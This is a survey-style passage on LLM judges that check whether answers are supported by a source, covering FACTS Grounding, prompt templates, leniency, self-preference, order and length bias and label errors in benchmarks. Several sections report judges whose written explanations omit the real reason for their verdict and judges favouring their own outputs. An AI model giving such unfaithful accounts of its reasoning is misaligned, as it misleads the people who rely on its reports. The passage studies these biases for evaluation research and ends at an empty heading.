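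A language model writes one token at a time, so a written explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes before it. The effect of this order on support verdicts is unclear. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge classified the opinions expressed in 299 conversations twice, the second time writing its evidence and reasoning before the verdict. It gave the same verdict in 275 cases, and the changes in the other 24 followed no consistent direction.

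A verdict alone doesn't show how certain the judge is. The judge can state a probability in its reply, or the developer can read the probability that the model assigned to the words of the verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable, since one can match the actual frequencies while the other does not. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge estimated which of two answers was better for 490 pairs. Its stated probabilities were off by 12 points on average, and the probabilities read from the verdict's words were off by 27. In one group of pairs, the judge's stated probability that the first answer was better averaged 69 percent, but that answer won 46 percent of the time. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the method of comparison can determine which kind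 of probability looks better, so this ranking may not hold for support verdicts.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard run by Google researchers, ranks language models by how well their answers keep to a given document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 human-written requests, half of which are private. Each request comes with an instruction to answer only from an attached document, which averages 2,500 tokens and can reach 32,000. An answer passes if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, as under the lowest-score rule for entailment checks.

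A model could score well under this rule by giving answers too vague to contain an error, such as that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request. If all three decide that it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. This check lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percent.

The three judges are Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leaderboard uses several because models tend to favour their own answers. Each judge scores a model by the share of its answers that the judge passes, and the model's final score is the average of the three. This can give a different result from a majority vote on each answer. If each judge rejects a different one of three answers, the average is 67 percent, but a majority vote would pass all three. The average can also hide wide disagreement. On the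 public requests, before the vagueness rule was applied, Gemini passed 70.8 percent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o passed 50.2 percent.

Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts by testing seven templates with each judge on about 400 human-labelled answers. The table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, in percent, with the chosen templates in bold.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
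|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 72.6 / 6.7 | 95.2 / 4.1 | 93.5 / 1.2 |
| Adapted from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 88.7 / 1.5 | 93.5 / 1.2 | 98.4 / 1.5 |
| All sentences labelled in one reply, then a verdict | **45.2 / 11.3** | 87.1 / 1.5 | 87.1 / 3.2 |
| One part of the answer at a time | 21.0 / 22.4 | 79.0 / 10.2 | 64.5 / 10.2 |
| JSON with a label, reason and excerpt per sentence | 46.8 / 30.8 | 69.4 / 4.1 | 53.2 / 11.6 |
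| The same, with stricter instructions | 33.9 / 35.5 | **56.5 / 5.2** | **32.3 / 17.2** |
| The strict version, with a second check of each sentence | 25.8 / 48.8 | 37.1 / 21.2 | 17.7 / 39.2 |

With the whole-answer template, the judges missed 73 to 95 percent of the unsupported answers, even though the template included an instruction to think step by step. With the chosen templates, they missed 32 to 56 percent and had false alarm rates of 5 to 17 percent.

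The two JSON templates are nearly the same. In the stricter one, the excerpt must fully entail the sentence, and the judge must call a sentence unsupported unless it finds indisputable evidence. It also has an extra worked example of a sentence that the source does not address. These changes lowered the miss rates by 13 to 21 points and raised the false alarm rates by 1 to 6 points.

Which template was best also depended on the measure. Jacovi and colleagues used macro F1, but ranking by balanced accuracy would have put a different template first for two of the three judges. For Claude, that would have been the template that presents one part of the answer at a time, which had a miss rate of 21 percent, compared with 45 percent for the template chosen by macro F1.

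These figures are rough. All the miss rates are multiples of 1/62, which implies that only 62 of the answers were unsupported, so each miss rate has a margin of error of up to 12 points. Choosing the best of seven templates on the same answers used to score them also tends to make that template look better than it is.

### The second version

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues updated the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. They kept the requests and the pass rule but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the prompt. On 320 answers that people had labelled, the new judges reached macro F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2 percent.

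The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 51 percent of the unsupported answers and flagged 17 percent of the supported ones. GPT-5 missed 32 percent of the unsupported answers and flagged 27 percent of the supported ones. With the earlier prompt, those rates were 72 and 7 percent, so a modest revision cut GPT-5's miss rate by 40 points. Its overall accuracy fell from 79 to 72 percent, because most of the answers were supported and the new prompt made it wrongly flag more of those.

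The new test also showed that miss rates measured on the first set of answers were a poor guide to those on the second. Cheng and colleagues ran the three original judges with the earlier prompt on the new answers. The judges' macro F1 was 53 to 60 percent, down from 70 to 71 percent in the first test, and the implied miss rates were 71 to 85 percent. The new answers may contain subtler errors, or the first test may have overstated how well the prompts worked, because it was also used to choose them.

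### How much of the source a judge needs

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested judges with and without the source, changing nothing else. On 1,100 claims from 11 collections, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the source and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but a higher price did not make up for the missing source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the passages did not say. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but when it was given them, it pointed to the price range that the answer had overlooked.

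The judge may not need the whole source. On 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11 percent of the text. The judge found 90.8 percent of the errors that people had marked, compared with 92.7 percent when it saw the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the team's preset target. The sources were short retrieved passages, and a long report could be harder to cut down. The selection may also leave out a sentence that cancels earlier support, like "But not really" in the children's story, because such a sentence may share few words with the claim.

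Extra material can harm a judge's accuracy more than missing material does. When given another question's source instead of the right one, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less damage and lowered the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 points. On news summaries, providing a correct human-written summary along with the article raised the false alarm rate from 31 to 70 percent, probably because the judge flagged true sentences that the human-written summary had left out. On questions with a single correct answer, however, supplying that answer helped.

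A judge that receives the whole source may also fail to use it. On one collection of long documents, giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9 to 70.0 percent. Thakur and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time than with several. Judging one passage at a time would fail for claim (b) if its two numbers came from different passages.

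The figures from Kumar and colleagues warrant some caution. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard set beforehand, and many of their counts rely on a second language model to match the problems the judge reported to the marked errors.

Labelled examples can help the judge more than any choice of passages. Tamber and colleagues gave the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors people had marked in them. On FaithBench, a collection of summaries of 75 articles chosen because automatic checkers often disagreed about them, this raised balanced accuracy from 65.9 to 79.5 percent for GPT-4o and from 68.8 to 84.0 percent for o3-mini. The method suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but not a product whose users bring new documents, because it has no labelled summaries of those documents.

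### Unstable verdicts, explanations and price

Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared judges' agreement with themselves when the prompt was reworded and when it was repeated unchanged. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching between two equivalent prompts changed even the majority verdict of 20 repeated trials on some of its ten questions, and concluded that "the judge" is a model together with its prompt.

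Model updates have a similar effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions at grading essays. Agreement with human graders clearly rose in two cases and fell in two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain from one release of the MiniMax models to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after one update, Mistral Small gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals it reviewed. None of these experiments concerned support verdicts, so the size of the effect on those verdicts is unknown. But if a provider updates the judge and a product's measured hallucination rate then changes, the developer can't tell whether the judge or the product caused the change without running both versions of the judge on the same answers.

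A judge's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates to pairs of answers. Judges favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, but their explanations did not mention the dates. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls such persuasive but unfaithful explanations "rationalization bias". Excerpts from the source are more useful to a reviewer than explanations, because a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the source and a person can see whether they support the claim, however the judge reached its verdict. Requiring excerpts may also improve the verdicts. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before.

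The price of using a judge depends mainly on how much it reads and how often. One pass through the FACTS documents takes about 4.3 million tokens. At the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give, this costs $1.29 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $21 with Claude Opus 4.8, for input alone. A product that checks a million such answers a day would pay $750 or $12,500 daily at the same prices. A template that sends each sentence separately, with the full document every time, multiplies the cost by the number of sentences. Written output adds to the cost, and a judge that explains its reasoning first also takes longer to reach a verdict. This delay matters little in an overnight evaluation, but users have to wait for it if the check runs before they see the answer.

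## Known biases of LLM judges

A judge is biased if its errors lean one way, for instance towards passing answers or towards answers it wrote itself. Random errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out when a developer counts verdicts over many answers. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported and a judge wrongly passes 30 of them but also wrongly flags 30 supported answers, its count of unsupported answers is still 100. If it wrongly passes 30 and makes no other errors, its count is only 70, even though it makes half as many mistakes. Running it on more answers would not correct this undercount.

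In much of the research on bias, judges choose the better of two answers. A check for support usually covers one claim or answer at a time, so some of the biases below can't affect it in the same way.

### Leniency

Leniency is a judge's tendency to pass items that it should reject. Jain and colleagues measured it on feedback for 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program and then judged every piece of it as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, because it was wrong or referred to code that the student had not written.

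Most judges rarely flagged valid feedback items but passed more than three quarters of the invalid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid items, and they unanimously flagged only 2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items but still missed 46.5 percent, and it had the highest false alarm rate, at 16.2 percent.

Jain and colleagues used LLM judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For the six models with human labels, the worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. That estimate was too low (75.2 percent against a true 92.8), so leniency was not the only problem. A majority rule, which passes an item if at least eight of the 14 judges pass it, was off by up to 14.8 points. Much of this error arose because the judges returned 9.7 percent of their verdicts in an unusable form, and the rule in effect counts a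 missing verdict as a vote against the item. After repairs reduced the missing share to 3.5 percent, the majority rule's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges flag it, did better than the majority rule. Its estimates of the share of invalid feedback were off by at most 2.8 points. It still missed 69.1 percent of the invalid items, compared with 80.8 percent for the majority, and it rejected 4.5 percent of the valid ones. The estimates are close because these errors nearly cancel. Among 1,000 items of which 75 are invalid, the veto would wrongly pass about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. It is therefore much better at estimating the share of invalid feedback than at identifying which items are invalid. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

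Their most accurate method estimates each judge's error rates and corrects for them. Write g for the true share of valid items from a model, f for a judge's false alarm rate and m for its miss rate. The share of items that the judge passes should then be

share passed = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)m

A regression fits g, f and m to all 196 combinations of model and judge. Without human labels it was off by up to 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can mean either good feedback or a lenient judge. With labels for one model's feedback, its error matched that of the best voting rule. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across different choices of the sixth model. The veto's 2.8 points is a worst case, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards the regression. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which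 is false if judges favour their own work.

These numbers may not apply to judgements of support, because comparing a claim with a text is a different task from working out what a program does and whether the advice would fix it. But judges of support can be lenient too. The original FACTS Grounding judges had miss rates well above their false alarm rates. Some judges from 2026 err in the other direction. GPT-6 Sol flags supported answers as unsupported, and some larger models give no verdict.

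### Reliance on the judge's own knowledge

A language model learns many facts in training, and these can influence its verdict on what a source supports. A judge that relies on its own knowledge can err in either direction. It will pass claim (f) of the trial example, that strokes can cause paralysis, which is true but has no support in the passage. If a source contains the misprint "Strokes never cause paralysis" and an answer repeats it, the judge will flag the answer even though the source supports it.

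Tamber and colleagues' test offers some evidence of the first error, since their judge passed most summaries that contained true information missing from the article. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the text supplied to the judge is wrong. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and asked whether the graded answer was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one, either a random name or term of the same type or a plausible alternative written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Half of the graded answers matched the reference, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

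The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a collection of science questions, before and after the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

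The judges did worst when the graded answer matched the wrong reference, often rejecting the answer despite the match. The drops were largest on SciQ. On PopQA, where most questions ask who someone is, GPT-4o lost 27 points with random replacements, while the other judges in the table lost at most 13.5.

The judges understood the task, because their accuracy barely changed when the replacement was a wrong answer the judge itself had given. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Judges seem to follow the text more closely where their own knowledge is weak, which is somewhat reassuring for products that answer from recent documents.

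Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. On SciQ with random replacements, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while worked examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, apparently because the judge used the extra text to argue from its own knowledge. With plausible replacements, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Choosing another judge helped more than any prompt. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on each of the four collections, although larger models within a family were not consistently better than smaller ones.

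Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to tasks such as fact verification, because a source document needs interpretation, whereas a reference answer states outright what the judge should accept. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which a passage says that people can treat most tooth pain at home and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. When asked whether one can treat a toothache without a dentist, a model repeated this advice. GPT-4o was asked whether the response matched the expected answer, "Yes", and rejected it because the advice was dangerous. A product may well need to block such an answer, but a safety check should do that. If a faithfulness score also penalises harmful advice, the developer can't tell from a low score whether the model misread its source or the source was bad.

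Such rejections may not be common. On 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. But Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2, when told to answer only from a passage, was about 31 points less accurate if the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned. They tested the model on writing answers, not judging them, so the result does not refute GPT-5's good performance with short references, but it does make it risky to assume that GPT-5 would perform as well with long passages. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models follow it more closely when answering, and developers could test whether this also works for judges.

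### Self-preference

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers above equally good answers from other models. A simple comparison of scores can't establish this, because the judge's own answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two explanations. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three people rated every answer on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input, and the same nine models then rated all the answers as judges. In simplified form, their regression is

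judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + d (if a related model wrote it)

The terms a and b account for a judge being harsher than people or less sensitive to differences in quality. The term c measures self-preference, and d measures preference for other models in the judge's developer's family. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

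The measured effects were far smaller than in this example. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by an amount equivalent to a score difference of about 0.02. That is small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 separated GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Jacovi and colleagues put self-preference on FACTS Grounding at 3.23 percent.

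The results for faithfulness, the quality closest to support, varied more. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on most other qualities. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, although the human raters saw little difference in faithfulness between the models. Most judges also showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. A developer therefore can't assume a judge will be too generous to its own answers when it checks them against a source.

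The estimates depend on how well the human scores capture quality. If the raters overlook a real advantage of the judge's answers, the regression counts it as self-preference. The raters' agreement was low by one measure (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81 percent of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated language models, so rater error is less likely to explain the whole effect.

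*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that fills gaps in a database with facts from Wikipedia passages. A judge then decides whether the passage entails each fact. As a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the language model inside the system, was more lenient towards the system's facts than DeepSeek-V3 was, but it was not more lenient towards facts from a rival method. Kang and colleagues interpret this as bias towards its own output. However, the rival method also used Qwen2.5-7B to produce its facts. Qwen may have been more lenient towards the system's facts because it had already approved them before the system accepted them, in which case it was partly repeating its earlier verdicts. Either explanation is a reason not to use a model to judge its own work.

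Kang and colleagues followed that rule by always using a different model as the judge. Given the family effect, a judge from another developer is safer still. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores, which requires human scores for a sample of similar answers. A judge's small preference can put close competitors in the wrong order on a leaderboard, but it matters less to a developer who tracks one product with one fixed judge, because the distortion is roughly the same every month.

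### Order and length

When a judge compares two answers, its choice should not depend on which it reads first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether order affected judges' choices, using 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models summarised each article, and four judges compared every pair of summaries in both orders, making 2,400 comparisons per judge.

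One study controlled for summary length before testing for order bias. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74 percent of the pairs in which the judge preferred the same summary both times, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The study then required every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article, and a program counted the words and sent each summary back to the model until it fitted. With the difference in length down to about one word, the longer summary won 57 percent. Some of the original advantage may not have been bias, because a longer summary can contain more useful information.

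*Faithful or Fabricated?* isolates the effect of length by padding one of two summaries with redundant text. The padding shifted 4 to 11 percent of the verdicts of five small open models towards the padded summary. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had an effect of the same size. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased both effects, perhaps because padding can look like completeness.

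With length controlled, the order of the summaries had a large effect. When a judge had to choose a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed its preference in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges tended to favour the summary next to the article, so they usually chose the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the outcome when a judge detects little difference in quality.

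When judges could answer "equal" and were asked to reflect on each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent in every combination of judge and layout. The judges became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent.

Order bias in this sense can't occur when a judge checks a single claim, because there is no second answer to favour. Other parts of the prompt's layout could matter, such as whether the source comes before or after the claim, or the order of the possible verdicts. The experiment with summaries does not test these, so a developer would have to vary them on labelled claims to see whether they affect the verdicts.

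The length effect also mostly disappears when judges rate one answer at a time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that their judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link effectively vanished once they controlled for the human scores, so the judges favoured longer answers no more than people did. The result doesn't show whether people overrate long answers too. That matters less for support than for general quality, because people labelling support have a source to check against.

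### Reluctance to return an undecided verdict

A judge may avoid some verdicts even when it has more than two to choose from. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that could label a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. "Lacking enough evidence" corresponds to this report's "not settled", while "conflicting" means the evidence contains both substantial support and a substantial objection. Xu counted how often judges chose "supported" or "refuted" when the correct label was one of the other two.

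One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted", with an average stated confidence of 96 percent.

The main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection, with evidence that human annotators had gathered. For the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the prompt included both sides, so a failed search could not explain why a judge missed one. The panel chose a side on 18.7 percent of these claims, and four newer judges did so on 21 to 48 percent. The newer judges also chose a side on 9 to 29 percent of the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence.

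The instructions strongly discouraged this behaviour. They described four situations that call for "conflicting", told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples. Xu also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. In another version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then used that list and the full instructions to decide. The table gives the results in percent.

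| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims: neutral instructions | Full instructions | Full instructions, evidence listed first | One-sided claims wrongly called conflicting: full instructions → evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63 | 29 | 18 | 9 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 30 | 22 | 5 → 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63 | 48 | 39 | 4 → 4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59 | 21 | 25 | 18 → 13 |

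Fuller instructions made every judge less likely to choose a side on conflicting claims. They also seem to have increased false reports of conflict by 2 to 15 percentage points, although Xu's paper describes this change inconsistently. Listing the evidence first clearly improved gpt-oss-120b but did not improve Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra also improved, but its false reports of conflict more than doubled.

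When a single vote for "conflicting" was enough to stop the panel from choosing a side, the share of conflicting claims on which it chose one fell from 18.7 to 10 percent, but its accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78 to 67 percent. A confidence threshold was no better, because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side (90 percent on average) as when it rightly did (93 percent).

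The judges could often detect the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported finding both in only 8 and 12 percent, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance for this test, so their results don't show whether they could detect the conflict.

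All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and "conflicting" is a hard label to apply. Xu started a human review in which two people labelled the same 20 claims. One called three claims conflicting and the other called two, with no claim in common. Some of the LLM judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The rates also varied with the service that ran the model. Two services running gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt returned the same verdict on only 78 percent of claims. The model chose a side on 48 percent of conflicting claims on one service and 39 percent on the other.

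When the evidence does not settle a claim, a judge that returns "supported" makes the measured hallucination rate too low, while a judge that returns "refuted" does not affect the rate, because the claim still counts as unsupported. Xu's rates combine both errors, so they do not show how often judges miss unsupported claims. When the evidence conflicts, the developer also has to decide whether evidence on both sides is enough to count as support.

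### Explanations that follow the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests for rationalisation, in which a judge's explanation omits the real reason for its verdict, by changing information that should be irrelevant. In the main experiment, one language model wrote two versions of the same summary, and five small open models judged which was better. The prompt sometimes labelled one version as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. Since both versions had the same content, any effect of the labels was an error.

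When the judges saw false labels, their explanations often changed even when the verdict did not. For Mistral 7B, about 43 percent of the explanations with an unchanged verdict used language that fitted the false label, compared with at most 10 percent for three of the other judges.

The labels affected verdicts too. When the judges were shown false labels and then the true ones, they changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts. This fell to between 5 and 22 percent when the judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could not edit. This procedure also produced many more ties, which was appropriate for summaries with the same content. The paper gives no confidence intervals. All five judges had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the effect on stronger models could be quite different.

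A support check can avoid this problem by not telling the judge who wrote the answer, but the judge may still rationalise. When Xu's judges listed the evidence before deciding, they sometimes went against what they had listed. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence pointing the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same on 23 of the 33 conflicting claims where it chose a side.

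When a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the probability of the verdict word also becomes useless as a measure of uncertainty. Xu's main prompt used this order, and in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, that probability was never below 99.998 percent, whether or not the verdict was right. The reasoning already stated the conclusion, so the probability measured only how likely the model was to repeat it.

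## Entailment checks and LLM judges on the same claims

The biases of LLM judges are a reason to prefer an entailment check only if the check makes fewer or less harmful errors on the same claims. Published scores rarely show whether it does, because each team chooses its own claims, sources and measure. Some teams have run both kinds of checker on the same items, and the better one depends on the kind of claim.

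### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, both checkers need the same claims, labels and evidence. In the main test by Faujdar and Kadvani, the entailment check read only 800 characters of each source, although the median document in the summarisation task was 3,458 characters long. A judge that read the whole document would have had an advantage unrelated to its ability to compare texts.

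Developers should set thresholds and choose prompts using data other than the claims being checked, because users won't have labels for those claims. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a decision model, which picks a verdict from a given set and returns it with a probability, but no explanation. Its probabilities separated good items from bad ones well on most of their benchmarks, but were often too high or too low overall. They recommend using ten labelled items to set the threshold.

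A comparison should also report both error rates, since balanced accuracy combines them. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran two commercial decision models and a general frontier model on the same 2,992 claims. They asked all three the same question and counted a probability of at least 0.5 as "supported". The results are in percent.

| Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
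|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 32.2 | 10.5 | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 33.4 | 11.0 | 77.8 |
| Frontier model as judge | 20.5 | 20.3 | 79.6 |

In a batch of 2,000 claims with 200 unsupported, decision model A would miss about 64 of them and wrongly flag 189 supported claims. The judge would miss 41 and wrongly flag 365. The difference may come partly from the threshold, because raising it would make the decision models stricter too. Hobbs and Hinson do not name the three models, so nobody else can repeat the test.

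### LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

Those claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection used in many comparisons of this kind. *MiniCheck* introduced it in 2024, combining ten existing sets of claims with human labels. The documents include news articles, interviews, council meetings and Wikipedia paragraphs. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. Contradictions are rare, so the collection mainly tests whether a checker detects missing support. MiniCheck came close to GPT-4 on this collection in 2024 at a small fraction of the cost.

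*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduces the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, which includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. RAGTruth contains answers from six older language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to three kinds of task: answering questions from web passages, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Annotators marked each hallucinated passage as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of question-answering responses with at least one marked passage ranged from 4.4 percent for GPT-4 to 51.2 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model.

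The leaderboard averages the balanced accuracies for the 11 sets, so RAGTruth, with 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims, has the same weight as AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places, with averages between 78.5 and 79.5 percent. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report that it scores 79.5 percent by combining the verdicts of the three models in the table. The 95 percent confidence interval for their score is about two points wide, so these averages do not reliably rank the leading systems.

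### How many of the labels are right

A score near 80 percent could mean that checkers misjudge a fifth of the claims or that some of the labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues investigated this with 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, which were the 11 sets in LLM-AggreFact plus HoVer, CoverBench and SciFact (a set of scientific claims). They kept roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported items.

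Checking every item by hand, at about four minutes each, would have taken too long, so four language models judged every item first. The team kept the items on which at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. GPT-4o mini, prompted as three separate judges, then assessed whether the explanation for the differing verdict covered the whole claim, followed logically and was faithful to the document. Two of the paper's authors examined each of the 344 items for which all three judges approved the explanation.

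They concluded that the original label was wrong for 117 items (6.7 percent of the total) and that 159 (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. The language model was wrong on the remaining 68. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52 percent of the items, and a second round removed disagreements caused by carelessness. The team corrected the wrong labels to produce a collection called ClearFacts and put the ambiguous items in another, called GrayFacts.

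GrayFacts contains the four kinds of ambiguity described earlier. In one case of unclear wording, the claim was that a betting company had apologised for a tweet, but the article quoted its spokesperson as saying, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." In a case that required outside knowledge, the reader had to know which phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish letter ñ.

Repairing the labels changed the checkers' ranking. The table shows the five checkers that ranked highest before the repair, with their macro F1 in percent and their rank among all nine.

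| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck 7B, a later and larger version of the trained checker, fell from second to fifth, but it is only half a point behind fourth place. Its four-point gap to o1 is more substantial.

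The procedure also favours language models. A label could be corrected, or its item set aside, only if a language model had disagreed with the label and given a convincing explanation. Nobody reviewed the wrong labels that only MiniCheck disagreed with. Seo and colleagues left the four models that selected the items out of the ranking, but other language models may well make the same mistakes as those four. The selection also helps explain why most scores on GrayFacts are far below chance. The scores measure agreement with the original labels, and language models tend to disagree with those labels on these items. So the repair shows that labels can decide a close ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are better.

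Seo and colleagues also caution against applying the label error rates to the full benchmarks, because they had removed unclear claims, balanced the classes and inspected only a fifth of the items. Label errors were much more common in some sets than in others. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's largest reported advantage is on the same set, where it caught 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported, compared with 21 for decision model A. Some of those 57 labels are probably wrong, which is a reason to doubt the advantage.

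### Worked examples and multi-step inference

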